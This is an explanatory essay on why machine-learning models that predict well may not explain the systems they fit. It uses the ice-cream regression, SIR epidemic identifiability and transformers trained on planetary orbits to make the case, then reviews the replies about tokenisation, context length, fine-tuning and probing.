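# When machine-learning models predict a system without explaining it

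## What a fitted model captures and what an explanation adds

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters. A computer sets the parameters so that the function's outputs match recorded data. This is curve fitting, whether the function is a straight line with two parameters or a neural network with billions, and the result is called a fitted model. Fitted models now forecast the weather and predict the shapes of proteins with great accuracy.

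Scientists also build models by starting with a mechanism, meaning the parts of a system and how they act on one another to produce what people observe. They write equations whose variables stand for the parts. Newton's account of the planets is a mechanistic model, with terms for the masses of the sun and Mars and for the force between them. An astronomer can use it to work out where Mars will be next spring, and also where Mars would go if the sun were half as heavy. The boundary between mechanistic and fitted models is not sharp, because most mechanistic models contain a few numbers that scientists have to fit to data.

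A fitted model and an explanatory model can make the same predictions. Because accurate prediction is one of the best signs that a theory is right, people tend to credit a fitted model that predicts well with understanding, a grasp of how a system works that lets its holder say why the system behaves as it does and what would happen if someone changed it. This does no harm when people need only the prediction, but it does when someone uses the model for a question that the fit never tested.

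### Fitting, held-out data and baselines

The owner of an ice-cream kiosk wants to predict sales from the day's temperature. On four days, at 15, 20, 25 and 30 °C, the kiosk sold 29, 43, 47 and 61 cones. The straight line closest to these points, meaning the one with the smallest sum of squared errors, is "sales = 2 × temperature". It predicts 30, 40, 50 and 60 cones, so the sum of squared errors is 1 + 9 + 9 + 1 = 20.

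Whether 20 is small depends on the comparison. A baseline is a deliberately simple predictor that a more complex one has to beat, and the usual baseline is the average. An owner who predicted the average of 45 cones every day would have a sum of squared errors of 520. R squared is the share of that variation that the model accounts for:

R² = 1 − (model's squared errors) / (baseline's squared errors) = 1 − 20/520 ≈ 0.96

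That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes from the same four days used to fit the line. A cubic curve has four parameters and can pass exactly through all four points, for an R squared of 1. Suppose the owner also sold 26 cones on a 10 °C day and 62 on a 35 °C day, and left both days out of the fitting. The line predicts 20 and 70 cones for those days, which is fairly close, but the cubic predicts −15 and 105. On these held-out data, the line has an R squared of about 0.85, still measured against a guess of 45 every day. The cubic has one of about −4.4, so it does far worse than the guess. Statisticians call this failure overfitting. It looks worse here than it would after a random split, because both days lie outside the range of temperatures used for fitting.

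This exercise doesn't show why people buy ice cream. Heat may make them want it. Or the beach may fill up only in the school holidays, which fall in the warm months, and the crowd may buy at the same rate whatever the weather. Either explanation could produce much the same line, and much the same R squared on held-out days from the same summers. But they predict different sales on a hot day in term time, so an owner deciding whether to open during a warm October needs to know which one is true.

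### Two cultures of modelling

Statisticians were debating the value of a good fit well before neural networks became common. In the best-known version of the argument, *Statistical Modeling*, Leo Breiman (2001) described two cultures. Members of the data modelling culture assume that a particular random process produced the data, such as a linear equation plus noise, then estimate its parameters and draw conclusions from them. Members of the algorithmic modelling culture treat the process as unknown and look for any function that predicts well on held-out data, also called a test set. Breiman guessed that 98% of statisticians belonged to the data modelling culture and thought that this was doing the field real damage.

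One of Breiman's consulting jobs shows how well the algorithmic approach can work. The US Environmental Protection Agency wanted a reliable way to tell whether a compound contained chlorine without paying a chemist to study its mass spectrum, a record of the weights of the fragments into which the molecule breaks. Breiman took 30,000 compounds of known structure, fitted a decision tree (a branching series of yes-or-no questions) to 25,000 of them and tested it on the other 5,000. It was right 95% of the time, both for compounds with chlorine and for those without. Chemical knowledge still went into the work, since Breiman designed the 1,500 candidate questions around known signs of chlorine.

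Conclusions drawn from a fitted model describe the model's mechanism, and they apply to nature only if the model resembles nature. Breiman made this point against data models, but it holds for any fitted model. A good fit is poor evidence of resemblance. With 30 variables to choose from, there are about 140,000 possible equations that use five of them. Breiman observed that many of these usually fit within 1% of the best one, yet each implies a different answer about which variables matter. An equation with readable coefficients is therefore not necessarily a mechanistic model, since many other equations may fit the data almost as well.

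Breiman argued that a model's ranking of variables is more trustworthy when the model predicts well. His main example used records on 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died, so predicting that everyone survives gives a baseline error rate of 20.6%. Logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of measurements into a probability, reached 17.4%, and a random forest, in which many decision trees vote, reached 12.3%. The regression gave most weight to variables 7 and 11, whereas the forest's accuracy depended on variables 12 and 17, and a forest that used either of those alone reached 14.3%. The regression barely beat the baseline, so its ranking deserved little trust, and nobody would have noticed without testing its predictions. This seems right, but variables 12 and 17 rise and fall together, so either can stand in for the other, and the forest's accuracy does not show which of them, if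 either, plays a part in the disease.

David Cox, whose model of survival times was among Breiman's targets, wrote a reply that the journal printed with the paper. He accepted that a black box may be the better choice when the future resembles the data, as in short-term economic forecasting or real-time flood warning. But much prediction concerns conditions that the data do not cover. Cox's examples were the future course of the British epidemic of variant CJD, the human form of mad cow disease, and the effect on cancer rates of cutting the medical use of X-rays by 10%. He thought that such forecasts become more and more tentative without some understanding of the underlying process.

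Galit Shmueli, a statistician then at the University of Maryland, turned the dispute into a distinction between two jobs. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, defines explanatory modelling as the use of statistical models to test causal explanations, and predictive modelling as their use to predict new observations. The best model for one job is often the wrong model for the other. The reason lies in a standard formula for the error that a model can expect on a new case:

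expected squared error = noise + bias² + estimation variance

Noise is the error no model could remove. Bias comes from giving the function the wrong form, and estimation variance comes from setting its parameters on a limited sample. A researcher who wants to explain tries to remove bias, because a biased function misstates the theory. A forecaster cares only about total error and will accept some bias for a larger cut in variance.

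So a false model can predict better than a true one. Suppose an outcome depends linearly on two causes. A model that omits the weaker cause is false, but by Shmueli's formula it predicts better on average whenever that cause's true effect is smaller than its standard error, which is the typical error in estimating the effect from the available data. Small samples and noisy measurements make this common. A model can also explain an outcome well without helping to forecast it. A regression of air fares on the same day's oil price may be a fair account of what drives fares, but it doesn't help forecast next month's fares, because nobody knows next month's oil price.

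Shmueli found researchers in ecology, economics and information systems treating R squared on their fitting data as a measure of "predictive power". It doesn't measure that, and it doesn't show causation either, because it measures only association. Shmueli advises treating explanatory power and predictive accuracy as separate qualities that every model has to some degree, and reporting both.

### Why explanation seems to need causes

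An explanation has to do more than describe something accurately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* gives the example of a bird guidebook entry, which may be entirely correct and still explain nothing that a biologist wants to know about the species. In the middle of the twentieth century, the philosopher Carl Hempel, whose work shaped the modern debate, proposed that to explain an event is to deduce it from laws of nature and the particular circumstances. On this view, explaining and predicting are nearly the same, because the same deduction can both predict and explain where Mars will be tonight.

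The best-known objection to Hempel's account of explanation concerns a flagpole. When the sun is at 45 degrees, a 10-metre pole casts a 10-metre shadow, and the laws of optics let us deduce the shadow's length from the pole's height or the height from the shadow. Both deductions meet Hempel's conditions, but only the first explains anything, because the shadow does not make the pole 10 metres tall. *From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) pairs the flagpole with the equally old example of a barometer, which reliably falls before a storm but does not cause it. A model fitted to shadows or barometer readings would predict held-out data very well, and its R squared would be the same whichever way the causation ran.

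Many philosophers concluded that Hempel's account leaves out causation. The most influential way of making that precise is James Woodward's, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) sets out. On this view, C causes E if some possible intervention on C would change E or the probabilities of its values. An intervention sets C from outside and can affect E only through C; the standard example is a randomised experiment. Sawing two metres off the pole shortens its shadow, but lengthening the shadow by banking up the ground doesn't change the pole's height.

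Woodward argues that an explanation must answer questions about what would have happened if conditions had been different, which also rules out irrelevant facts. We can predict that a man who takes birth control pills will not become pregnant, but the pills do not explain this, because he would not have become pregnant without them either. Causal claims also differ in how much conditions can change before they fail. Under Hooke's law, a spring's restoring force grows in proportion to its stretch. This holds only until the spring is stretched too far, whereas Newton's law of gravity holds over a far wider range of masses and distances.

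Some philosophers think that explanations need not cite causes, and give as examples those that appeal only to the shape of a network. Knowing a cause is also different from knowing a mechanism, since a randomised trial can establish that a drug speeds recovery without showing what it does in the body. Philosophers dispute how much detail a mechanism needs. Carl Craver regards even the classic model of the nerve impulse as a sketch, because it leaves out how the channels in the cell membrane open and close, while others reply that leaving out detail can improve an explanation. An explanation need only imply something true about the effects of interventions to be distinguished from a fit.

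### Seeing, acting and imagining

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, developed much of the mathematics of causation. In *Causally Colored Reflections on Leo Breiman's "Statistical Modeling"* (2020), he recalls that he first thought Breiman was separating models that describe data from models of the process that generates the data, and that he was unhappy with the weight Breiman put on prediction. Pearl's own scheme sorts questions rather than models into three kinds.

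Some questions are about what people observe, such as how likely a storm is when the barometer is falling. A model fitted only to records of past readings and weather estimates this probability well.

Other questions are about the effects of an action, such as how likely a storm is if someone pushes a barometer's needle down with a finger. The records contain many falling needles, but air pressure moved the needle in every case, so estimating the chance of a storm directly from the records gives the wrong answer.

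The last kind of question is about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. These counterfactual questions can stay open even after a perfect experiment. Suppose half of the patients who take a drug in a trial die, and so do half of those who take a placebo. The drug may do nothing, or it may save every patient who would otherwise have died and kill every patient who would otherwise have lived. Either way, the trial results would be the same. But a patient who took the drug and died would have died without it if the drug does nothing, and would have lived without it if the drug saves some patients and kills others.

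Fitted models usually learn from recorded observations. A theorem shows that, without further assumptions, such observations are almost never enough to answer the other two kinds of question.

### One epidemic curve, two diseases

The early weeks of an epidemic show the problem in numbers. The SIR model, which goes back to work by William Kermack and Anderson McKendrick in 1927, is about the simplest mechanistic model of an infection. It divides a population into three shares: S, the people who can still catch the disease; I, those who have it and can pass it on; and R, those who have recovered or died and can do neither. Three equations give the change in each share per day:

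dS/dt = −βSI

dI/dt = βSI − γI

dR/dt = γI

The transmission rate β is the number of people one infectious person would infect per day if everybody were susceptible. The recovery rate γ is the rate at which infectious people stop being infectious, so the average infectious period is 1/γ. The model multiplies S by I because a person in S can become infected only by meeting someone in I.

At the start of an epidemic almost everyone is susceptible, so S is close to 1 and the equation for I reduces to dI/dt ≈ (β − γ)I, which describes exponential growth at the rate β − γ. We can therefore estimate only β − γ from early case counts, not β or γ separately. The height of the curve doesn't help, because nobody knows how many people were infected on the first day or what share of cases is reported.

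Now take two diseases. One has β = 0.4 and γ = 0.2 per day, the other β = 0.3 and γ = 0.1. Both grow at 0.2 per day, so cases double about every three and a half days, and the early data fit both equally well. Almost everything else about them differs:

| | β = 0.4, γ = 0.2 | β = 0.3, γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Early growth rate per day | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Average infectious period | 5 days | 10 days |
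| Reproduction number, β/γ | 2 | 3 |
| Share infectious at the peak | about 15% | about 30% |
| Share infected by the end | about 80% | about 94% |
| Growth rate if transmission halves at the start | 0 | 0.05 |

The reproduction number, R₀, is the average number of people one case infects in a fully susceptible population, and it determines the final size of the epidemic. Dividing the first equation by the third gives dS/dR = −R₀S, whose solution is S = e^(−R₀R) when the epidemic starts from a few cases. At the end nobody is infectious, so if z is the share of people who caught the disease, R = z and S = 1 − z, which gives z = 1 − e^(−R₀z). The solution is about 0.80 for R₀ = 2 and about 0.94 for R₀ = 3.

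The bottom row of the table matters most to a government. Halving transmission, say by closing schools and offices, lowers β from 0.4 to 0.2 in one disease, and growth stops. In the other, it lowers β from 0.3 to 0.15, and cases keep growing, doubling every two weeks. A fitted exponential curve cannot predict these outcomes because its single growth rate does not separate transmission from recovery.

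When several mechanisms fit the same data equally well, as they do here, the problem is called underdetermination, and waiting for more case counts resolves it slowly. The growth rate at any moment is βS − γ, so when a tenth of the population has caught the disease, the two epidemics are growing at 0.16 and 0.17 per day, a difference that would be hard to detect in noisy case counts. Throughout that time, a fitted curve could predict the next few days very well. Doctors could distinguish the mechanisms much sooner by following patients to find out whether they stay infectious for five days or ten. A town could also do so by halving its contacts and observing how the epidemic changed. The first method measures part of the mechanism and the second is an intervention, and the case counts contain neither kind of evidence.

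Having the SIR equations does not guarantee a good prediction. Both pairs of parameters belong to a mechanistic model, and an epidemiologist who chose one pair because it fitted the early counts would be no better placed than someone who had only fitted a curve. The model is also crude, since it assumes that everybody mixes with everybody else. Its advantage is that β and γ stand for quantities that can be measured, so an epidemiologist can see what is still unknown.

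### Two different mistakes

Accurate predictions don't guarantee that a model represents the parts of a system and their interactions, or that the people using it understand the system. Researchers have to test whether a given model represents them. Posner and colleagues argue that today's scientific models remain predictors, but the evidence they review is mixed. In models trained on protein sequences, researchers have found internal features that match known binding sites. In models trained on gene activity in single cells, a similar search found patterns of genes that are active together rather than the pathways by which one gene controls another.

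The other mistake is to think that people understand a system because they have a model of it. This can be an error even if the model represents the system's mechanism faithfully, because a mechanism buried in millions of parameters does not let anyone say why things happen. Philosophers disagree about how far an opaque model can still help its users understand a system, and part of the disagreement is over what "understand" means. In *Is machine learning good or bad for the natural sciences?*, Hogg and Villar (2024) ask whether a program that accurately predicts and controls a robot arm "understands" the arm. They accept that one could say so in an operational sense, but reply that natural scientists mostly want an account of the hidden structure that produces the data. They write that Edwin Hubble and Milton Humason's discovery that the universe is expanding mattered for what it revealed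 about the universe's age and evolution, and that few would have cared about a neural network that predicted the redshifts of other galaxies.

The two mistakes need different checks. To check the model, one can test its predictions after an intervention, or look inside it for quantities that behave as the system's parts do. To check the users, one can ask them what would happen if something changed, and why, and see whether they can answer without just running the model again. A hospital manager who fits an exponential curve to this week's admissions to plan next week's beds, and knows that it is only a curve, makes neither mistake. The same manager would go wrong by using the curve to decide whether to close the schools.

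## Planetary orbits: a model that predicts positions but not forces

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler worked out the shape of the planets' orbits from Tycho Brahe's records of Mars's position in the sky. Each planet moves along an ellipse with the sun at one focus, and the line from the sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. These rules predict positions very accurately, but they don't explain why orbits are ellipses, and they don't help with problems that aren't about orbits.

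Isaac Newton supplied the reason in 1687. Any two bodies attract each other with a force

F = G·m₁·m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Together with Newton's laws of motion, this formula yields Kepler's ellipses, and it also covers tides, falling stones and the paths of spacecraft. A planet's acceleration is the force on it divided by its own mass, so m₁ cancels and leaves a = G·m₂/r². A record of positions therefore reveals the star's mass, because a heavier star bends the path more sharply, but it reveals almost nothing about the planet's. A planet ten times heavier could follow the same path under ten times the force.

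A fitted model can predict a planet's positions without even representing the shape of its orbit. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), the philosopher David Freeborn fits a neural network to a small set of Brahe's observations of Mars in two ways. The first version predicted Mars's position in the sky directly from the date. It matched the observations and reproduced the loops in which Mars seems to move backwards, but nothing in it represented the shape of an orbit. The second version had to calculate the position from an ellipse around the sun. It found a period of 687.05 days, against a modern value of about 687, and an eccentricity (0 for a circle, near 1 for a very long ellipse) of 0.096, against 0.093. Freeborn grants that this version started with much of Kepler's insight built in.

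A bolder hope is that a large general-purpose model, trained on enough positions, would progress by itself from Kepler's description of orbits to Newton's account of the forces behind them. Keyon Vafa of Harvard and three colleagues at MIT ran the best-known test of this idea.

### Ten million solar systems

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, simulated ten million solar systems. Each had one to ten planets and a star of 0.5 to 5 solar masses, and the orbits had the same range of shapes as those of known planets around other stars. They recorded 1,000 positions for each system at regular intervals, a week apart in half of the sequences and six months apart in the others. They left out the planets' pull on one another, which is tiny.

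They then trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, with 109 million parameters. A transformer works on tokens, which are symbols from a fixed list, so they divided the range of each coordinate, from −50 to 50 astronomical units (one AU is the distance from the earth to the sun), into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token. Each position takes two tokens, one for x and one for y, for a total of 20 billion. They trained the model to predict each position from the ones before it, just as developers train language models to predict the next word.

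The transformer's predictions on held-out solar systems had an R squared above 0.9999. That alone would be weak evidence. R squared compares predictions with the average position, which is easy to beat because a planet is rarely near it. The transformer also beat a tougher baseline, which predicts that the planet will stay where it was last seen. The transformer's mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than this baseline's one step ahead and about 1,000 times smaller a hundred steps ahead.

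### What the model favours when the data leave a choice

Vafa and colleagues wanted to test whether the transformer had learned more than positions. Many functions can fit the same small dataset, so a learner has to guess which one produced it. The no-free-lunch theorem implies that, averaged over all possible functions, no way of guessing is better than any other. Each learner therefore does well only on the kinds of function it tends to guess, and this tendency is called its inductive bias. A physicist who sees a few measurements of a planet will guess functions of masses, distances and velocities. Vafa and colleagues reasoned that the transformer should do the same if it had learned Newtonian mechanics.

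To make this precise, they define a world model as a set of states and a rule that assigns every input to one of them. The simplest of their examples is a walker on a line with five positions. The walker starts at position 1, and each token is a step right, a step left or a pause. "Right, right, left" and "pause, right, pause" are different inputs, but both end at position 2 and so have the same state. After training a network to predict legal steps, they ran the probe as follows:

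1. Toss a coin for each state and label it 0 or 1, so that every history ending at position 2, say, gets the same label.
2. Show the network 100 labelled histories and fine-tune it on them, which means continuing its training on the new task.
3. Record its predicted labels for histories that were not among the 100.
4. Start again from the original network with new coin tosses, 100 times over.

Step 3 has no single right answer, because the 100 examples may leave some states unlabelled, so Vafa and colleagues look at the pattern of answers across all the repetitions. The inductive bias towards respecting state is high if the network gives the same answer to two histories that end in the same state. The inductive bias towards distinguishing state is high if, across the repetitions, it gives different answers to histories that end in different states. Both measures are scaled so that 1 is perfect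 and 0 is no better than an uninformative model. The probe needs both because a network that answered 1 to everything would respect states perfectly but distinguish none of them.

On the five-position line, every step the transformer predicted was legal, but it scored only 0.48 for respecting states and 0.68 for distinguishing them. The LSTM, an older type of network, scored higher, at 0.78 and 0.92.

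The test needs a continuous version for planets, because no two moments have exactly the same state. Here the state consists of masses, relative positions and relative velocities, and each of the 100 small tasks was to predict a random weighted sum of those quantities. Vafa and colleagues compared the transformer with an "oracle", a simple model that received the true state as its input. The oracle gave similar predictions for similar states across tasks. The transformer often gave similar predictions for very different states, and different predictions for nearly identical ones.

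### Five laws of gravity

Because the probe is abstract, Vafa and colleagues also tested the transformer on force, the quantity Newton's theory is best known for. They fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet in our solar system, using 1% of the true forces as examples. Its predictions for the remaining points were poor in both size and direction.

Next they fine-tuned it on the size of the force alone, using about 10,000 simulated systems, and looked for the law that its predictions followed. They did this by symbolic regression. A program builds formulas out of a few operations (here addition, multiplication, inverse, sine, cosine and the exponential function) and searches for a short one that reproduces a set of numbers. They ran the search on five random samples of the transformer's predictions, which they call galaxies:

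| Sample | Formula for the force (m₁ planet, m₂ star, r distance) |
|---|---|
| True law | m₁·m₂ / r² |
| Galaxy 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) · 1/(1/r + m₂) |
| Galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19·m₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of these formulas do not contain the distance. The one for Galaxy 1, ignoring its sine term, describes a force that grows with distance. The same search on the oracle's predictions returned the true law all five times, although the oracle only averaged the forces at the two most similar known states.

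The five formulas came from different samples of one fine-tuned transformer's predictions. Symbolic regression returns a formula even for numbers that follow none, so getting five formulas doesn't show that the network contains five theories. If the predictions had followed one wrong law, the five searches should have found roughly the same wrong law. Their disagreement is evidence that the predictions followed no simple law. Vafa and colleagues write only that the transformer extrapolates "as if" it had a different law for each sample, which is a more cautious claim than the table might suggest.

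One objection is that positions alone can't determine the force, because they don't reveal the planet's mass. Vafa and colleagues addressed this in two ways. For every system in the force-size test, they included the true force at two moments in the fine-tuning data. The masses don't change within a system, so the model only had to work out how the force varies with distance. They also trained a new transformer on ten million pairs of bodies with comparable masses, recording both bodies' positions around their common centre of mass. The ratio of the bodies' distances from that centre gives the ratio of their masses. The probe results were no better, and the recovered law was m₁/eʳ.

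### Othello, and what next-move prediction needs

In Othello, two players place discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip each other's discs. Vafa and colleagues trained five kinds of network on the move lists of 20 million games. Although the lists never show the board, which determines the legal moves, each trained network's top prediction was a legal move more than 99% of the time.

The probe results were again weak. The transformer trained on 20 million games scored 0.70 for respecting the board and 0.62 for distinguishing boards, while a transformer that had never seen a game, fine-tuned on the same small tasks, scored 0.71 and 0.84. But the training did help on another task. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned both to say which colour had more discs on the board, the trained transformer was right 96% of the time and the untrained one 75%. So a network that scores low on the probe may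 still have learned a good deal about the board.

The researchers have a plausible explanation of what the orbit model learned, based on networks trained to predict legal moves in Othello. Two different boards can allow exactly the same moves, and a network that only has to name a legal move gains nothing by telling them apart. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to write out the whole board, it often produced one with some discs wrong but the correct legal moves. The transformer was also worse at distinguishing boards that allow the same moves (0.46) than boards that don't (0.62). Training seems to have preserved roughly as much information about the board as the task needed, and a model may likewise be able to predict a planet's next position without representing the force on it.

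### Language models and the same test

In an appendix, Vafa and colleagues tested three general language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which, unlike the transformer, had been trained on thousands of physics books. They gave each model a planet's position at 450 moments and the size of the force at ten of them, and asked for the force at the other 440. The prompt described the planet and its sun but called the forces only "outcomes". They repeated this for five solar systems, and most of the answers were poor.

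The puzzle is easy for anyone who thinks of gravity. At one labelled moment in the printed example, the planet is at (−26.06, −7.01), so r² is 728.3, and the outcome is 2.9077 × 10⁻⁵. The product of r² and the outcome is 0.02118, and at another labelled moment it is 0.02119. Dividing this product by r² at each remaining moment gives the missing outcome.

All three models date from the first half of 2025, and several generations have followed them. No one seems to have published a rerun of this test on newer models, but researchers have given them related, harder tasks that require experiments. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models in 22 simulated worlds with unfamiliar forces. The models placed particles in each world, observed what happened, and then submitted a program to predict the motion and a written explanation. The strongest models passed about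 half of the worlds and repeatedly failed on those with hidden features, such as invisible particles. The model with the smallest prediction errors did not give the best explanations, so fit and explanation differed here too.

*Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) went further and did not tell the models that there was anything to find. The models could push, throw and build things in a simulated room where one physical law was usually altered. OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra identified the altered law and backed it with experiments in 16.7% of runs, and eleven other models never did. When given an explicit task and a clue, GPT-6-Astra succeeded in 28.6% of runs. Neither study settles whether current models would still fail to notice an inverse-square law in ten numbers, because both also test curiosity and experimental design.

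### A reply about tokens and memory

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Ziming Liu, Sanborn and colleagues at Stanford (2026) trace the transformer's failure to two design choices, neither of which has much to do with physics.

One obstacle to learning the force law is the use of tokens. Coordinate bins 3,500 and 3,501 are neighbours in space, but the network starts with a separate random list of 768 numbers for each and has to learn during training that they are close. Liu and colleagues took the transformer released by Vafa's group and looked for a weighted sum of those 768 numbers that would recover the coordinate. The best one had an R squared of only 0.86. When they used it to reconstruct a circular orbit, the result was four fuzzy clouds. Without a precise position, the network can't accurately compute a planet's distance from the sun, which it needs for the inverse-square law.

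They studied the problem on a smaller scale with simple waves in place of orbits. If V is the number of bins and D the number of training tokens, the map's shortfall from perfection followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15

Doubling the number of bins multiplies the shortfall by about 2.5, and doubling the data divides it by about 2.2, so doubling the bins takes more than twice the data to keep the shortfall the same. The alternative is to drop the bins and feed in coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried that and found that it worked worse. Liu and colleagues found that this was because small errors grow when the network builds a long forecast on its own previous outputs, until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies away. They added random noise to the past positions during training so that the network would learn to recover from errors. With that change,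 and with the best settings for each method, ordinary numbers beat tokens at every amount of data they tried.

Their other culprit is memory. A transformer's context length is the number of past positions it can use, and Vafa's had a context of 1,000. Newtonian mechanics needs very little history. For a short time step Δt,

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + Δt² · a(t)

where r is now the planet's position as seen from the star, and a is its acceleration. The first two terms continue the planet's last step in a straight line, and the last term bends the path towards the star. A network that sees only two positions has to work out that bend. A network that sees a hundred can find the ellipse that passes through them and follow it round.

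Liu and colleagues trained networks with different context lengths, then searched their internal activations for weighted sums that matched particular quantities. With a context of 2, they could read out the force almost perfectly (R squared 0.999) and the ellipse's dimensions and orientation less well (about 0.9). With a context of 100, they could read out the ellipse almost perfectly (0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). The long-context network gave better forecasts, because an ellipse drawn through a hundred points is less sensitive to noise than a force computed from two. Choosing between the two networks on predictive accuracy would therefore favor the one that fits ellipses.

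The width of the bins also matters. Over one week, the bending term for the earth is about 0.0145 AU, roughly the width of one of Vafa's bins (0.0143 AU). At Jupiter's distance, it is about a twenty-seventh of a bin. A transformer using those bins could hardly have learned much from two or three neighbouring positions, but over a long stretch of orbit the rounding errors average out.

The short-context result is less general than the claim that the network learned Newton's laws. Every planet in Liu's data orbited a star of the same mass, so the network needed only one fixed rule for getting acceleration from position and did not have to represent the star's mass. In Vafa's data the stars' masses differ, so two positions no longer determine the next, and a network would need at least a third to infer the mass. Liu and colleagues also used only one time step, while Vafa's group mixed two. It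 is an open question whether Liu's method would have worked in the original experiment.

### A reply about fine-tuning

Christian Internò of Bielefeld University and colleagues think that the transformer did contain much of the physics, and that the test destroyed it. Fine-tuning changes all of a model's parameters. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, repeated the orbit experiment with the parameters frozen and fitted only a linear readout, a fixed weighted sum of the activations in one layer, to predict the force. They tested it on 50 sets of orbits with settings outside the range of the training data:

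| Method | Correlation with the true force | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear readout of the frozen transformer | 0.91 | 24.5% |
| Linear readout of the raw positions | 0.45 | 65.2% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer only | 0.65 | 45.3% |
| Fine-tuning the whole transformer | 0.05 | 81.5% |

The comparison with raw positions rules out the possibility that the readout produced the result alone. When Internò and colleagues ran symbolic regression on the readout's predictions, they got a 1/r² term plus a leftover term that depended on the distance and the star's mass. This is much closer to Newton's formula than the sines of cosines in the earlier table, but it isn't the same formula.

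They also looked at what fine-tuning had changed. The middle and later layers changed most, and afterwards the most-altered neurons carried less information about the planet's speed and distance and about as much as before about mass. They attribute this to overly narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had exactly one solar mass, so the network could lower its error by relying on constants. This explanation fits the test on our own solar system. It fits the five strange formulas less well, because Vafa and colleagues describe the systems in that experiment as having stars of many different masses.

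Fine-tuning can also mislead in the opposite direction. Internò and colleagues tested several networks on a simulated supernova, which all of them predicted badly. When the networks were kept frozen, readouts of the gas's energy reached correlations of about 0.2 at best. Fine-tuning a whole network raised the correlation to 0.71, so an evaluator who relied on fine-tuning would have credited the original network with knowledge it gained during the test.

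This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know what a model contains, but less so for Vafa's question, which was how a foundation model behaves when people adapt it to new tasks. Fine-tuning is a normal way to adapt a model, and if it erases the physics the model had learned, the user can't make use of that physics. Users could instead train only a readout.

### Reading a quantity out of a model

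A linear readout shows that information about the force is in the network. It does not show that the network uses a force to make its predictions, and with orbits there is a particular reason for doubt. Rearranging the formula for the next position gives

a(t) ≈ [r(t + Δt) − 2r(t) + r(t − Δt)] / Δt²

so the next position and the last two yield the acceleration by nothing more than adding, subtracting and scaling, which is all that a linear readout does. The late layers of any accurate predictor must hold the next position, and if they still hold the last two as well, the acceleration is there for the taking. This would be true of a network that did nothing but continue ellipses. It might explain why Liu's long-context networks, which encode ellipses so cleanly, still gave an R squared of about 0.9 for the force.

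The readout might also succeed on an untrained network. Even before training, a large network turns its inputs into thousands of curved functions of position, and a weighted sum of enough such functions can approximate 1/r². Applying the same readout to a transformer with random parameters would test this, but Internò and colleagues' controls for orbits don't include one. They did find that the readout works best in the ninth of the twelve layers and less well in earlier ones, which is some evidence that its success depends on training.

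Freeborn seems right that a readout that an investigator trains afterwards is evidence that the model carries certain information, but isn't part of what the model can do unless someone builds it into the system people actually run. Othello shows the same gap between the information a model carries and what it can do. Before Vafa's study, Neel Nanda and colleagues had read the board out of an Othello network's activations, but Vafa and colleagues found that networks trained on the game still don't generalise according to the board when they learn a new task.

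To test directly whether a network uses the force, an experimenter would alter the activations that encode it, leave everything else alone, and check whether the next predicted position moves by the amount that Newton's law requires. Neither Liu's nor Internò's main experiments include this test, though researchers have run similar ones on small networks whose internal algorithms they had worked out.

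Christou, Kar and colleagues provide some indirect evidence in *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (November 2026). They trained transformers on 100,000 sequences of simulated orbits, a hundredth as many as Vafa used. When they also trained one to output each planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit, its squared error in forecasting positions fell from 0.86 to 0.14 AU² on average over five training runs. They discarded the extra output before forecasting, so the extra training must have changed the part of the network that predicts positions.

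But the version that learned forces best was not the best at forecasting ordinary orbits, and its force predictions weren't very good either. After fine-tuning on 25 true forces per orbit, the average cosine between its predicted directions and the true ones was 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.34 for a plain transformer. The true force always points from the planet to its star, and the input includes both positions. Christou and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network, so Internò's objection applies to these numbers, which come from a single training run of each version.

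### Is an ellipse-fitter a world model?

In the February 2026 blog post *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, Liu argues that the original result is weaker evidence against transformers than people thought. Most people can judge where a thrown ball will land without solving Newton's equations, probably by extending a curve, and nobody concludes that they have no model of the world. Liu writes that world models "are not unique". On this view, a transformer that continues ellipses has a perfectly good world model, namely Kepler's.

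If the star's mass is known, Kepler's description and Newton's contain the same information about a single planet. The planet's position and velocity determine its ellipse, its place on the ellipse and its direction of travel, and those in turn determine its position and velocity. Vafa's two measures for games depend only on which inputs share a state, so they could not distinguish a model that uses Kepler's description from one that uses Newton's. The version for planets can, but only because it uses weighted sums of Newton's quantities, which are simple functions of velocity and complicated functions of an ellipse. A model that fits ellipses perfectly might do badly on it for that reason alone. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that their probe can only test for a world model specified in advance, and they did not run it with Kepler's.

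Liu and colleagues take a harder line in the joint paper than Liu does in the blog post. They write that prediction is "necessary but not sufficient" for a world model, and speculate that only a network that has found the underlying mechanism will cope with situations unlike any in its training data. The two positions are compatible if one specifies which questions the model is meant to answer. In the post, Liu suggests that ellipses suffice because the training task is so narrow, and that having to predict chaotic systems as well would push a model towards learning forces.

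Giving a small planet a sudden shove would show the difference between the two kinds of network. A network that computes a force from the last two positions should predict correctly again once it has two positions from after the shove. A network that fits an ellipse to the last hundred positions will be using points from two different orbits for another hundred steps. Liu and colleagues did not try this experiment, but it would be easy to run.

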